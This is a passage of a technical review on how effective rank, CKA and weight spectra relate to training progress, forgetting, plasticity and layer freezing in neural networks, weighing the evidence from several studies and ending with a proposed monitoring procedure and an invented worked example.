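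The test does not establish that each weak direction matters. Any ten directions out of two thousand may be too few to answer science questions, and Li and colleagues do not report a comparison with ten random ones. A test with four answer options can also miss damage to the model, because deleting the strongest directions could have worsened its predictions without changing the order of the options. Measuring the loss on ordinary text would show whether this happened.

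Ben-Artzy and Schwartz got a compatible result for factual knowledge. They trained probes to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from the activations of Pythia and Mamba. A single direction dominates the variance in Pythia, while Mamba spreads its variance much more evenly. Yet removing the top principal directions lowered probe accuracy by similar amounts in both models, and so did keeping only the top ones. If Pythia's dominant direction had held most of the factual information, removing it should have lowered accuracy more in Pythia than in Mamba. Ding and colleagues' deletions in BERT also suggest that the dominant directions don't hold all the information, since probe accuracy fell as the weak directions were removed.

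### What changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, to make it follow instructions or solve problems. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, through three such stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. Direct preference optimisation trains it to give a preferred response more probability relative to a rejected one. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards rewards the model's own answers when a program can confirm they are correct, for instance in mathematics.

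Effective rank rose steadily during the first two stages and fell steadily during the third. Li and colleagues connect the rise with memorising the training examples and the fall with less varied answers. Their evidence for the second connection comes from competition problems, which they counted as solved if at least one sampled answer was correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than its predecessor with 16 samples per problem but fewer with 256, which means it had become more reliable at finding common solutions but worse at finding rare ones.

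The evidence on supervised tuning is less direct. Li and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and tuned each one separately on two sets of conversations. The two versions of a checkpoint behaved less alike with more pretraining. A language model acting as judge preferred the version tuned on the first set in 14% of comparisons for early checkpoints and 9% for late ones. Effective rank rose over the same checkpoints, but the additional pretraining could have caused both changes. For the same model, higher SciQ accuracy went with lower rank, so rank does not have a consistent relation to progress in pretraining.

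The three stages of Tülu differ in data and order as well as method, and each occurred once. The opposite trends in rank were observed in this particular sequence. To attribute them to reinforcement learning and supervised tuning themselves, someone would have to apply both methods to the same model and task.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made that kind of comparison in *RL's Razor*, but measured similarity instead of rank. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on new tasks, such as mathematics and science questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability on unrelated benchmarks.

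The representations of each tuned model were also compared with the original's on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that includes only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised tuning. Because the paragraphs were unrelated to the new tasks, the low score indicates that supervised tuning had altered the model's response to text in general.

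This is compatible with the falling rank in Tülu, because a layer can lose some effective rank while nearly all its inputs keep the same neighbours. A steady fall in rank during reinforcement learning therefore need not mean a large change in the representation.

Supervised tuning changes the representation more, but that may not be why it causes forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several explanations in a small network that learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a curve fitted to each quantity explains.

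| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| Change in the output probabilities on the new task (KL divergence) | 0.96 |
| Change in the weights (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
| Change in the activations (better of two measures) | 0.55 |

Change in the activations predicted forgetting poorly because the same amount of change went with different amounts of forgetting under the two training methods. The activation measures were plain distances, so a measure that ignores rotations might have done better. But no measure of hidden layers can account for all forgetting, since a calculation by Ramasesh and colleagues shows that a network can forget while its hidden layers stay frozen.

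Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would change the small network's output probabilities least, and used those labels for supervised tuning. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. The scores of 0.94 and 0.56 therefore describe the effects of the two methods on the data they were given, and supervised tuning on different data might leave the representation much closer to the original.

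## Controlled training runs: does rank forecast success or failure?

Correlations within a single training run can't show whether rank matters, so researchers also train many networks under different settings and compare rank with the outcome.

Gowda and Mittal did this with 4,084 small networks on an artificial task. A fixed matrix, the teacher, turned random lists of 64 numbers into target lists of 64 numbers, and each network had to reproduce the targets. The networks had between 1 and 64 hidden layers and differed in activation function, optimiser, starting weights and the use of shortcut connections. At chosen epochs, Gowda and Mittal recorded the lowest stable rank of any layer and sorted the runs into four categories:

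- **High rank throughout:** the stable rank was above 1.5 at every recorded epoch.
- **Collapse and recovery:** it fell to 1.5 or lower, but ended above 1.5 and more than 0.1 above its minimum.
- **Persistent low rank:** it fell to 1.5 or lower and did not recover.
- **Persistent rank-one collapse:** both its minimum and its final value were at most 1.05, and the final effective rank was at most 1.5.

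A run succeeded, by their strictest threshold, if its training loss ended below 0.001.

| Category | Runs | Success rate | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rank throughout | 1,746 | 35.11% | 0.0887 |
| Collapse and recovery | 187 | 82.89% | 0.00001 |
| Persistent low rank | 1,045 | 40.96% | 0.0223 |
| Persistent rank-one collapse | 1,106 | 0.90% | 0.3676 |

Runs whose rank collapsed and then recovered had by far the highest success rate, but they made up only 155 of the 1,206 successful runs. About 613 of the successful runs kept a high rank throughout, and about 428 stayed at a low rank.

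### What the categories measure

The categories depend on the rank at the final epoch, and success depends on the loss at that same epoch. Learning the task may itself raise the rank, in which case rank recovery and success partly measure the same event. Gowda and Mittal therefore call the link an association rather than a forecast.

In these runs, a training loss near zero shows that a network fitted its 32 training examples, but not that it learned the teacher's rule. Each example had 64 input values, and even a single linear layer can fit any targets for 32 linearly independent input vectors.

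In a grid of 6,804 runs with three random seeds, all 2,846 runs classified as rank-one collapse already had a stable rank of 1.05 or less after the first update. The category therefore identifies networks whose activations were nearly one-dimensional from the start and stayed that way, not networks that collapsed during training. Half the grid started from rank-one weight matrices, which made this outcome more common (54.4% of those runs, compared with 29.3% of runs with the default starting weights).

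Because Gowda and Mittal's formulas don't centre the activations, a stable rank near 1 can mean either that one pattern separates the inputs much more strongly than any other or that every input produces nearly the same activations. In the first case, the network can still classify better than chance, because a classifier that picks the largest of ten linear scores can divide a single line into ten intervals, one for each class. Gowda and Mittal argue instead that a rank-one representation makes chance accuracy inevitable in classification. In the second case, the network can hardly tell the inputs apart. Centring would remove the shared activation, and the small differences left over could have any rank, so a centred measure might miss this kind of failure.

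A run's settings explain much of its outcome. All three optimisers used a learning rate of 0.001, and after adjustment for the other settings and the category, plain gradient descent had 99.85% lower odds of success than Adam. Most runs had only 1,000 updates, so many of gradient descent's failures may be due to steps that were too small. Gowda and Mittal measured how well different predictors separated successful runs from failed ones, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was 0.946 for the settings alone, 0.966 for the settings and category together, and 0.774 for the final rank alone.

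The category still helped predict success somewhat after they adjusted for optimiser, activation function, architecture, depth and teacher rank. Runs that recovered had 4.59 times the odds of success of runs with high rank throughout (95% interval 2.39 to 8.81). Persistently low-rank runs succeeded slightly more often than high-rank ones in the raw figures, but had 0.29 times their odds of success after the adjustment. The adjustment did not include the starting weights, even though half the grid started with deliberately low-rank ones.

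### Forecasting from the first part of a run

Because a forecast can use only what is known before training ends, Gowda and Mittal classified 2,268 runs again after 10%, 25% and 50% of training. After 25%, rank had collapsed and then expanded in 618 runs, and 35.8% of these eventually succeeded. Another 930 runs were still near their lowest rank, and 4.9% of these succeeded. The odds of success were 10.6 times as high in the first group, and this ratio stayed between 7.35 and 15.71 across 20 combinations of thresholds for collapse and recovery.

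This result is better evidence than the final categories, but it is weaker than it appears from the 82.89% figure, because nearly two thirds of the runs that had begun to recover later failed. The early category is also much broader than the final one, since only about 123 of the same 2,268 runs counted as collapse and recovery at the end of training.

The early forecast doesn't control for training settings. If most of the stuck runs were deep networks trained with plain gradient descent, someone could have predicted their failure from the settings alone. A useful test would compare runs that differ only in seed and check whether early rank predicts the outcome better than the loss at the same epoch does. Gowda and Mittal haven't tested the forecast as a rule for stopping runs.

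### The same categories in image networks

Gowda and Mittal trained 306 networks on CIFAR-10 and found mixed results. Fully connected networks without shortcuts followed the earlier pattern, with an average training loss of 0.84 when the rank recovered and 2.01 when it stayed low.

In 192 convolutional networks without shortcuts, the relation between high rank and success was reversed. All 18 networks that kept a high rank failed. They were 32 layers deep, used sine activations and trained with plain gradient descent. The gradient had vanished in every layer, and their rank stayed high because they had learned nothing. The networks with low loss mostly had a low stable rank. One of them, the network with 90% accuracy discussed earlier, finished just above the stable-rank cutoff for rank-one collapse, but its lowest effective rank was 10.4.

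Rank-one collapse remained a reliable sign of failure. All 41 convolutional networks that met the definition classified images at chance level. But Gowda and Mittal chose the effective-rank threshold using these same networks, so they treat the result as a consistency check, not independent confirmation.

Vision transformers that avoided collapse succeeded more often than those that were recovering from it, unlike in the artificial task, where a dip and recovery was the better sign. After 25% of training, 31 of the 48 networks had never collapsed, and 90.3% of those succeeded, compared with 73.3% of the 15 that had begun to recover. The other two were stuck, and both failed. The reported odds ratio of 12.78 between recovering and stuck networks rests on those two runs.

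### Rank in 108 small language models

Kulkarni and colleagues asked the same question about language models. They trained 108 OLMo-style models in six sizes, from 4 million to 75 million parameters (not counting the embeddings), on between 8 billion and 128 billion tokens. For each size they varied the batch size, learning rate, final learning rate, amount of data and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

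They mainly studied the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which holds the output weights. They also measured the effective rank of the final activations at the last token of each text. The table compares both with the loss on held-out text from the training distribution. The first three rows are rank correlations, where a negative value means a higher effective rank goes with a lower loss.

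| Comparison with loss | Unembedding weights | Final activations |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.699 | 0.773 |
| Adjusted for model size and amount of data | −0.209 | −0.008 |
| Adjusted for training settings | −0.130 | −0.122 |
| Extra share of variance explained, beyond size, compute and data | −0.003 | 0.009 |

Before adjusting for model size and data, both kinds of rank seem to predict performance, but in opposite directions. Most of this relationship disappears after the adjustment. (For the unembedding, one table in the paper gives −0.130 and another gives −0.261, but both are weak.) Models with almost the same loss could also have very different ranks. Among the smallest models with a loss of about 6.5, the effective rank of the unembedding ranged from 10% to 80% of its maximum.

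The effective rank of the final activations was a slightly better predictor of performance after further training. It explained an extra 7.1% of the variance in loss on Python code, but only 3.0% on mathematical web text. Kulkarni and colleagues don't consider either kind of rank a reliable guide to fine-tuning.

The effects of individual settings help explain why the raw correlations are misleading. Larger batches consistently raised the rank of the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that this is because common tokens dominate small batches and push many of the matrix's rows in similar directions. But the loss first fell and then rose as the batches grew. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, though the smallest models performed best with weak decay. Ending training at 10% of the peak learning rate instead of near zero raised the rank of the unembedding and worsened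 the loss, but it lowered the effective rank of the final activations.

Runs with more training data had higher rank and lower loss, which seems to support using rank as a sign of quality. But some of the increase in rank could come from batch size, because Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of updates roughly constant, so the runs with more data also had larger batches.

Adjusting for settings is a limited test of whether rank affects loss, because if a larger batch lowered the loss by raising the rank, adjusting for batch size would hide that effect. The cases where rank and loss rose together are therefore more useful evidence, since they show that raising the rank is not enough to improve a model. Kulkarni and colleagues describe their evidence as observational and recommend experiments that change the rank directly while holding other factors fixed.

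The link between the unembedding's rank and loss may also grow stronger with model size. The adjusted correlation was −0.483 in the 75-million-parameter models and was not statistically significant at any smaller size. This is weak evidence, since there were 18 models per size and several settings to adjust for, but it is a reason not to assume that rank is irrelevant in larger models.

Low rank did coincide with one practical weakness, sensitivity to quantisation (storing weights at lower precision). Some of the smallest models had very low-rank unembeddings because of weak weight decay. They performed well until Kulkarni and colleagues quantised them, and then their loss rose sharply.

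### Late degradation in small Pythia models

Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters get worse near the end of pretraining, a problem called saturation. Earlier papers cited by Kulkarni and colleagues attribute it to the low rank of the unembedding. Because those papers covered Pythia almost exclusively, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model to match Pythia's smallest configuration. Its architecture differed only in that each layer applied attention before the MLP, while Pythia applies both in parallel.

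| Model | Effective rank of the unembedding | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | dropped sharply | got worse |
| Matched OLMo model | no collapse | did not get worse |
| OLMo model with 8 billion tokens and small batches | fell gradually to a much lower level | did not get worse |

The third model shows that a low-rank unembedding does not by itself make the loss rise. This evidence is limited, because the model trained on much less data and might have degraded later.

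This test doesn't establish Kulkarni and colleagues' further claim that low rank is not necessary for saturation, because the only model that saturated also had its rank collapse. They conclude more cautiously that low rank and saturation occur together and may have a common cause. They suspect the parallel layers and note that Pythia's unembedding had a much larger top singular value, but they didn't test either explanation separately. They also point out that the rank fell abruptly in Pythia and gradually in the low-rank OLMo model, so the speed of the fall might matter more than the level.

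They misreport an earlier result that affects how one reads this dispute. They credit Li and colleagues with finding that low effective rank leads to more memorisation of short phrases, but in the original study that memorisation increased during the expansion phase, while the rank was rising.

### When a network loses the ability to learn

After training through many changes in its data or task, a network may learn new tasks more slowly or less well than a newly initialized one. Researchers call this loss of plasticity and distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting.

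Early evidence that rank might be involved came from reinforcement learning. A Q-network estimates the future reward of each action. Its training targets depend partly on its own estimates for the next situation, a method called bootstrapping. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that the rank of these networks' features falls during training. On Atari games, the rank still fell with four times as much recorded play, so a shortage of data did not explain the fall.

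That paper defines "effective rank" differently from Roy and Vetterli, as the number of singular values needed to reach a chosen share of their sum, such as 99%. For the earlier layer with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, this definition gives 100, while Roy and Vetterli's entropy-based definition gives 89.

The paper reports a strong association between falling rank and poor performance, without claiming that rank is the only problem. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) later tested networks that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour on three collections of tasks, and found the association much less general. Rank and performance were directly related only in restricted settings, and the relation disappeared when the researchers varied the training settings more widely. Bootstrapping alone could not explain the fall in rank. According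 to the paper, several other factors can affect both rank and performance, a difficulty that Kulkarni and colleagues also met in language models.

Work on long sequences of tasks gives a more specific mechanism. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on Online Permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits differently. As the networks lost plasticity, the effective rank of their representations fell and more of their units died, meaning that they gave a constant output. Methods that stopped units from dying greatly reduced the loss of plasticity, which the paper presents as evidence that dead units are one cause of it.

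This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the number of dead units and the outcome improved. But they didn't intervene on the rank itself. Since dead units limit a layer's rank, the falling rank could be a by-product of the units dying.

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) found the same combination in four kinds of network, including residual networks and vision transformers. As training accuracy declined over a series of tasks, the share of dead or duplicate units rose and effective rank fell. The paper's theory suggests that a rise in rank can also be harmful. Units may become duplicates when training lowers the rank, and may freeze when training raises it until they saturate, meaning their outputs hardly respond to their inputs.

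Dead and duplicate units are hard to repair with gradient descent. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training input gets no gradient, so its incoming weights don't change. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights get identical gradients, so they remain identical. Weak directions carried by distinct, active units can still grow, as the second mode of the linear network did.

Effective rank can't distinguish a layer that has lost capacity from one that is still early in training. Suppose a layer of 100 units consists of 50 identical pairs, and the 50 distinct patterns are uncorrelated and equally strong. Its effective rank is 50. Another layer has 100 distinct patterns, 50 of strength 1 and 50 of strength 0.001, and its effective rank is 50.4. The first layer may have permanently lost half its capacity, while the second may just be early in training. Counting dead and duplicate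 units would tell them apart.

Low rank is therefore best treated as a symptom of lost plasticity and a reason to make this closer check. The experiments support a causal role for dead units, but they don't show that raising the rank by other means would restore a network's ability to learn.

### Spectra of weights instead of activations

Researchers can compute weight spectra without reference inputs, even if a developer publishes a model but not its training set. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the singular values of weights in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. The larger singular values grew faster than the smaller ones, so the effective rank fell. The directions with the largest singular values stabilized well before training ended.

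In these experiments, low rank was associated with success. Yunis studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly but performs well on new data only after much longer training. The rank of all the weight matrices fell as performance on new data improved. Neither change happened without sufficient weight decay. Networks trained on random labels ended with higher-rank weights than networks trained on the true labels. As with the activations, weight decay could have caused both the low rank and the improvement.

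Yunis also found that weight decay lowered the rank of weight matrices, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues found that it raised the rank of a different matrix, the unembedding. The unembedding has one row for every token, and common tokens can strengthen a few directions far more than the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps any one direction from dominating, which would make the singular values more even. The effect of weight decay on the rank of one matrix therefore can't be assumed to hold for the whole network.

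The best-known claim for weight spectra is that they reveal a model's quality without any test data. It comes from the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, whose authors fit a power law to the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. If ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues of size λ, then

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

According to the theory, well-trained layers mostly have α between 2 and 6. Lower values suggest overfitting, and higher values suggest underfitting.

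This α differs from the exponent used earlier for activation spectra. If the j-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−a), the number of eigenvalues larger than λ is proportional to λ^(−1/a). Differentiating this count gives an eigenvalue density proportional to λ^(−1−1/a), so α = 1 + 1/a. As α rises from 2 to 6, the slope a falls from 1 to 0.2, so a larger α now means a flatter spectrum.

### Changing the spectrum without changing the function

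*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) challenges the claim by changing a network's weights while trying to keep its behaviour the same. A metric that measures how well a model works should also stay nearly the same.

Their simplest case is a two-layer ReLU network. Multiplying all the first-layer weights by a positive number b and dividing all the second-layer weights by b leaves the output exactly the same for every input, because ReLU units scale with their input. The eigenvalues of the first layer, however, are multiplied by b². With b = 10, the largest becomes 100 times as large, and the corresponding value in the second layer becomes one hundredth as large. Any metric that depends on the absolute size of the eigenvalues can therefore take almost any value in networks that compute the same function.

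The exponent α passes this test because it depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues. To test α further, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks reached an average accuracy of 96.8%, and the average α was between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer, as the theory predicts. They then changed one layer at a time, either resetting it to its pre-training weights or giving it new random weights.

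| Layer reset to its starting weights | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 |
| 2 | −6.3 |
| 3 | −1.9 |
| 4 | −1.4 |
| 5 | −1.7 |
| 6 | −7.0 |

Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer did little harm to accuracy but often moved α far above 6. Drawing new random weights for any layer reduced accuracy to roughly chance level, but α fell in a similar range, and some of these networks still had a "good" α of around 5. The average rank correlation between α and accuracy was −0.053. In two image models and two versions of GPT-2, where the researchers could only draw new weights, this correlation ranged from −0.134 to 0.006.

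The resets only roughly preserve the network's function. After a reset of the third layer, the network gave the same answer as before on 96% of the test images, but its loss rose by about 0.3 nats, which means the typical probability it gave to the right digit fell by about 26%. A defender of α could also argue that a reset layer is untrained, so a value above 6 describes it correctly. The experiment counts more against using α to judge the whole model than against using it to check whether one layer has been trained. Even the second use has problems, because newly drawn layers sometimes fall in the good range by chance.

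In a different experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the spectrum during training by giving the layers singular values with a chosen α and training only the directions. They found no meaningful difference in test accuracy between networks with α fixed at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20. Fixing the spectrum lowered accuracy compared with ordinary training, to about 90% in the last group, but choosing α in the supposedly ideal range did not lessen the drop.

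The spectrum still matters at the extremes. In another experiment, networks that started with α between 1 and 3, where a few directions dominate the weights, failed to generalise. This fits the poor results of the rank-one networks in Gowda and Mittal's study. Networks that started above 6 learned, and their α moved towards the usual range. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that trained models tend to fall between 2 and 6 partly because of standard starting weights and how gradient descent changes them, rather than because good performance requires it.

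They recommend measures that use data as well as weights, but a similar objection applies to activation spectra. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. If that unit carries the day–night pattern from the earlier example, the pattern grows from strength 1 to strength 10, and both effective rank and linear CKA show a large change. Gradient descent is unlikely to make exactly this rescaling during a run, but two runs that start with different balances between incoming and outgoing weights can learn the same function and finish with different activation ranks.

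## Using the signals to freeze layers, stop training or choose checkpoints

A measure that can detect when a layer has settled should make it possible to save computation without making the network worse. The most direct way is to freeze the layer, which means no longer updating its weights. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and takes roughly twice as much computation. Freezing the layers nearest the input removes their share of the backward pass, but their forward pass must still run because later layers need their outputs.

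### Freezing on a fixed schedule

The bottom-up pattern led Raghu and colleagues to propose Freeze Training. In their convolutional network, they froze each layer after a fraction of the training time equal to its number divided by the total number of layers. The third of ten layers would train for the first 30% of the run. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks in the same way. If all ten layers require the same amount of computation, this schedule removes 45% of the backward pass, or about 30% of all the computation. Raghu and colleagues claim that freezing saves computation but don't give a measured figure.

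They also report that freezing improved generalisation on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. They compare the effect to early stopping, with a different stopping point for each layer. But early stopping can help a network that is still changing, so the better accuracy does not show that the layers had stopped changing.

Raghu and colleagues also fixed the freezing schedule in advance and did not use SVCCA to adjust it during training. Their experiment therefore tests whether layers can be frozen from the bottom up, but not whether SVCCA can be used to decide when to freeze each one.

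### Freezing when a layer looks settled

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe *Egeria*, a system that uses activations to decide when to freeze layers during training. They first analysed a finished run of a 56-layer residual network. Its PWCCA distance from the final state levelled off several times, then fell again when the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Freezing each part of the network only during its flat stretches would have saved 45% of the computation. But this analysis needs the finished network, and PWCCA took about ten times as much computation as the measure they eventually used.

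Egeria waits until the training loss has stopped changing quickly, and then works as follows:

1. It copies the current network, stores the copy's weights as 8-bit integers and runs it on the CPU. It replaces this reference copy periodically.
2. At regular intervals, it runs the same batch of inputs through both networks. For the earliest group of layers still training, it compares how the two networks arrange the inputs relative to one another, much as CKA does. The difference is called the group's plasticity.
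3. It smooths the recent differences and fits a straight line to them.
4. It freezes the group when the slope has stayed below a threshold for a set number of evaluations in a row (ten in the 56-layer network), and moves on to the next group.
5. It unfreezes every layer if the learning rate has fallen by a factor of ten.

On seven vision and language models, Egeria reached the accuracy of ordinary training in 19% to 43% less time. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it took 28% less time. When Wang and colleagues tuned two other freezing rules to save as much time on that task, accuracy fell by 1.5% and 2.6%.

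In the 56-layer network, halving the required number of evaluations or doubling the slope threshold froze layers too early, which hurt accuracy and saved little extra time. Halving the threshold prevented nearly all freezing. A flat slope doesn't always mean that a layer has converged, because a layer that moves away from each new reference copy at a steady speed would also produce one. The final accuracies suggest that this was not a serious problem in the networks tested, though unfreezing may have corrected some early mistakes.

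Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested CKA more directly in *SmartFRZ*. They fine-tuned image networks on CIFAR-100, then repeated the training and froze each layer when its CKA with the finished network levelled off. For ResNet-50, this saved 48% of the computation, and accuracy was 81.75%, compared with 81.68% for full training. For VGG11, it saved 44%, and accuracy was 74.89%, compared with 74.95% for full training.

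This is good evidence that a CKA plateau can identify layers that are safe to freeze. But the networks had already trained on ImageNet and needed only ten more epochs, and the method requires a finished network for comparison. SmartFRZ trains a small predictor to imitate the CKA decisions from a sample of each layer's past weights, so the predictor can be used on new networks without a finished version of each. The table shows results for ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

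| Method | What it reads during training | CIFAR-10 accuracy and time | ImageNet accuracy and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | nothing | 77.48%, 711 minutes | 76.89%, 780 minutes |
| Fixed linear schedule | nothing | 74.99%, 615 minutes | 75.45%, 626 minutes |
| AutoFreeze | size of the gradients | 72.82%, 630 minutes | 74.06%, 682 minutes |
| SmartFRZ | past weights | 77.64%, 538 minutes | 76.80%, 621 minutes |

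The fixed schedule lowered accuracy by 2.5 and 1.4 percentage points, so freezing does not always improve generalisation as it did in the experiments by Raghu and colleagues. SmartFRZ saved an average of 22.4% of training time with almost no loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less convincing than the ImageNet one because even full training reached only 77.48%, whereas the smaller 56-layer network in the Egeria experiments reached 92.1%. Ordinary training shortened to the same total time would be another useful baseline.

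### What freezing can and cannot save

Layers do not always settle in order from first to last. In the SmartFRZ experiments, layer 30 of ResNet-50 levelled off before layers 10 and 20. Freezing a layer before the ones that precede it saves less computation, because the backward pass must still go through it to reach them. The frozen layer's representation can also keep changing. As *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out, a frozen neuron can receive different inputs if the parameters before it are still changing.

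If all the earlier layers are frozen too, the same input always gives the same output, so the system can store the outputs and skip the forward pass as well. Egeria does this, but it contributed less than 10% of speed-up. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the outputs of the first block of ResNet-50 take up 21.3 times as much space as the images. Wang and colleagues give at most 5.3 times for the same network. This fourfold difference would arise if Wang and colleagues counted four bytes for each number in the images and Yang and colleagues counted one.

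Storing outputs also conflicts with augmentation, which normally alters each image differently in every epoch. Egeria reuses the same altered copies, and Wang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. But Yang and colleagues find that storing outputs without suitable augmentation severely reduces accuracy. Their method stores extra versions of the channels that respond most differently to a flipped image, and compresses the stored data. It saves up to 24.4% of the computation and 48.4% of the memory with little loss of accuracy, but makes training slightly slower.

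The order in which layers settled during the original training may also be a poor guide to which layers to freeze later. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) studies continued pre-training, in which an already trained model learns from more data. Training the shallow layers and freezing the deep ones worked better than the reverse, and better than training all the layers.

### Choosing self-supervised models without labels

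Researchers usually choose the settings of a self-supervised image network by testing its features on labelled images. Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe for cases where no labels exist. With this method, researchers train a network with each candidate value of a setting and keep the value that gives the network's outputs the highest effective rank. If several values tie, they take the first one that reaches that rank.

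The table compares this rule with choosing by labelled ImageNet accuracy and with choosing by the slope of the spectrum (α-ReQ). The figures are ImageNet accuracies for classifiers trained on the networks' outputs. VICReg, SimCLR and DINO are training methods, and the temperature controls how sharply the training loss favours the best match.

| Setting | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by spectral slope |
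|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, learning rate | 59.7% | 59.7% | 36.2% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 56.9% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 56.9% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| DINO, student temperature | 64.8% | 64.8% | 53.3% |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 54.6% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Across the nine settings tested, RankMe's choices averaged about 0.3 percentage points behind those made with labels. It did worst on DINO's teacher temperature, where its choice also averaged 3 points behind on other datasets. When Garrido and colleagues trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, RankMe's choice was 1.5 points behind for SimCLR's temperature but almost level for the VICReg setting they tested.

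High rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance in these experiments. Some networks with full-rank outputs performed poorly, and the best VICReg network for recognising cars did not have the highest rank. On iNaturalist, the projector had 8,192 outputs but the rank could not realistically exceed 2,048, so Garrido and colleagues had to set an upper limit instead of taking the highest value.

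RankMe's success in selecting between finished runs of the same method does not justify using it to choose a checkpoint within one run. In the Pythia and OLMo-2 models discussed earlier, accuracy on science questions kept improving after the expansion phase, while effective rank fell. Stopping at the checkpoint with the highest rank would therefore have ended training too early.

### One number per epoch

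La, Ugail and colleagues (2026), in *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, propose a signal that doesn't require comparing pairs of checkpoints. After each epoch, they average the activations of each of four layers over a validation batch, which gives one number per layer. They apply two statistics borrowed from the analysis of brain recordings. One measures whether fluctuations in these numbers persist over many epochs, and the other measures how much the synchrony between the layers' fluctuations varies over time. They rescale the two statistics and add them to form a combined index, and use its standard deviation over five epochs as a possible sign of convergence.

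| Network | Dataset | First epoch below 0.30 | Epoch where accuracy levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 15 | 22 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 14 | 24 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | never | 22 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 4 |
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 40 | 55 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 27 | 52 |

The signal came seven epochs before accuracy levelled off in DenseNet-121, but nine epochs after in the vision transformer, where the index later became much more volatile. In VGG-16 it came 25 epochs before, when accuracy was still improving, so it would have been a bad reason to stop training. The results also depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.30, the paper's table puts the DenseNet-121 signal at epoch 24, after accuracy has levelled off, although the text gives epoch 15 for every threshold.

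La and colleagues trained each of their nine combinations of network and dataset only once, and they present the signal as a hypothesis. As tested, it could not have been used during training, because the rescaling uses the lowest and highest values from the whole run. More fundamentally, the index relies on a layer's average activation, which CCA and CKA discard when they centre the data. A layer could replace all its patterns over the inputs without changing this average, so an index that barely changes is weak evidence that the representation has stopped changing.

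### A procedure for monitoring a run

The evidence supports a more cautious procedure. No published test has validated this exact combination of steps, but each guards against a known error.

1. Fix the reference inputs and switch off augmentation and any other randomness. Otherwise, some of the measured change will come from the inputs.
2. Use many more inputs than the layer has units, because small samples inflate similarity scores and distort the spectrum.
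3. Measure the noise floor by repeating each comparison on a second set of inputs. Running the first set again is no use, because it gives the same score. The gap between the two sets shows how large a difference must be before it counts.
4. Compare each checkpoint with a recent one, since the final network doesn't exist yet. Also compare it with an older one, to detect slow drift.
5. Plot one similarity measure and one spectrum summary, such as debiased linear CKA and effective rank. Each detects changes that the other misses.
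6. Check the held-out loss, because a representation can stop changing before the network stops improving. To decide whether to freeze a layer, continue training from one checkpoint both with and without the layer frozen, and compare the two losses.

In this invented example, a layer has 500 units, and the researcher uses two sets of 20,000 inputs and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. The learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 after 45,000 updates. The second set of inputs gives effective ranks within 1 of the table's, and values of 1 − CKA within 10%.

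| Updates | CKA with the previous checkpoint | CKA with ten checkpoints earlier | Effective rank | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.998 | 0.78 | 48 | 1.90 |
| 40,000 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 55 | 1.80 |
| 60,000 | 0.99998 | 0.998 | 58 | 1.62 |
| 90,000 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 60 | 1.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 60 | 1.55 |

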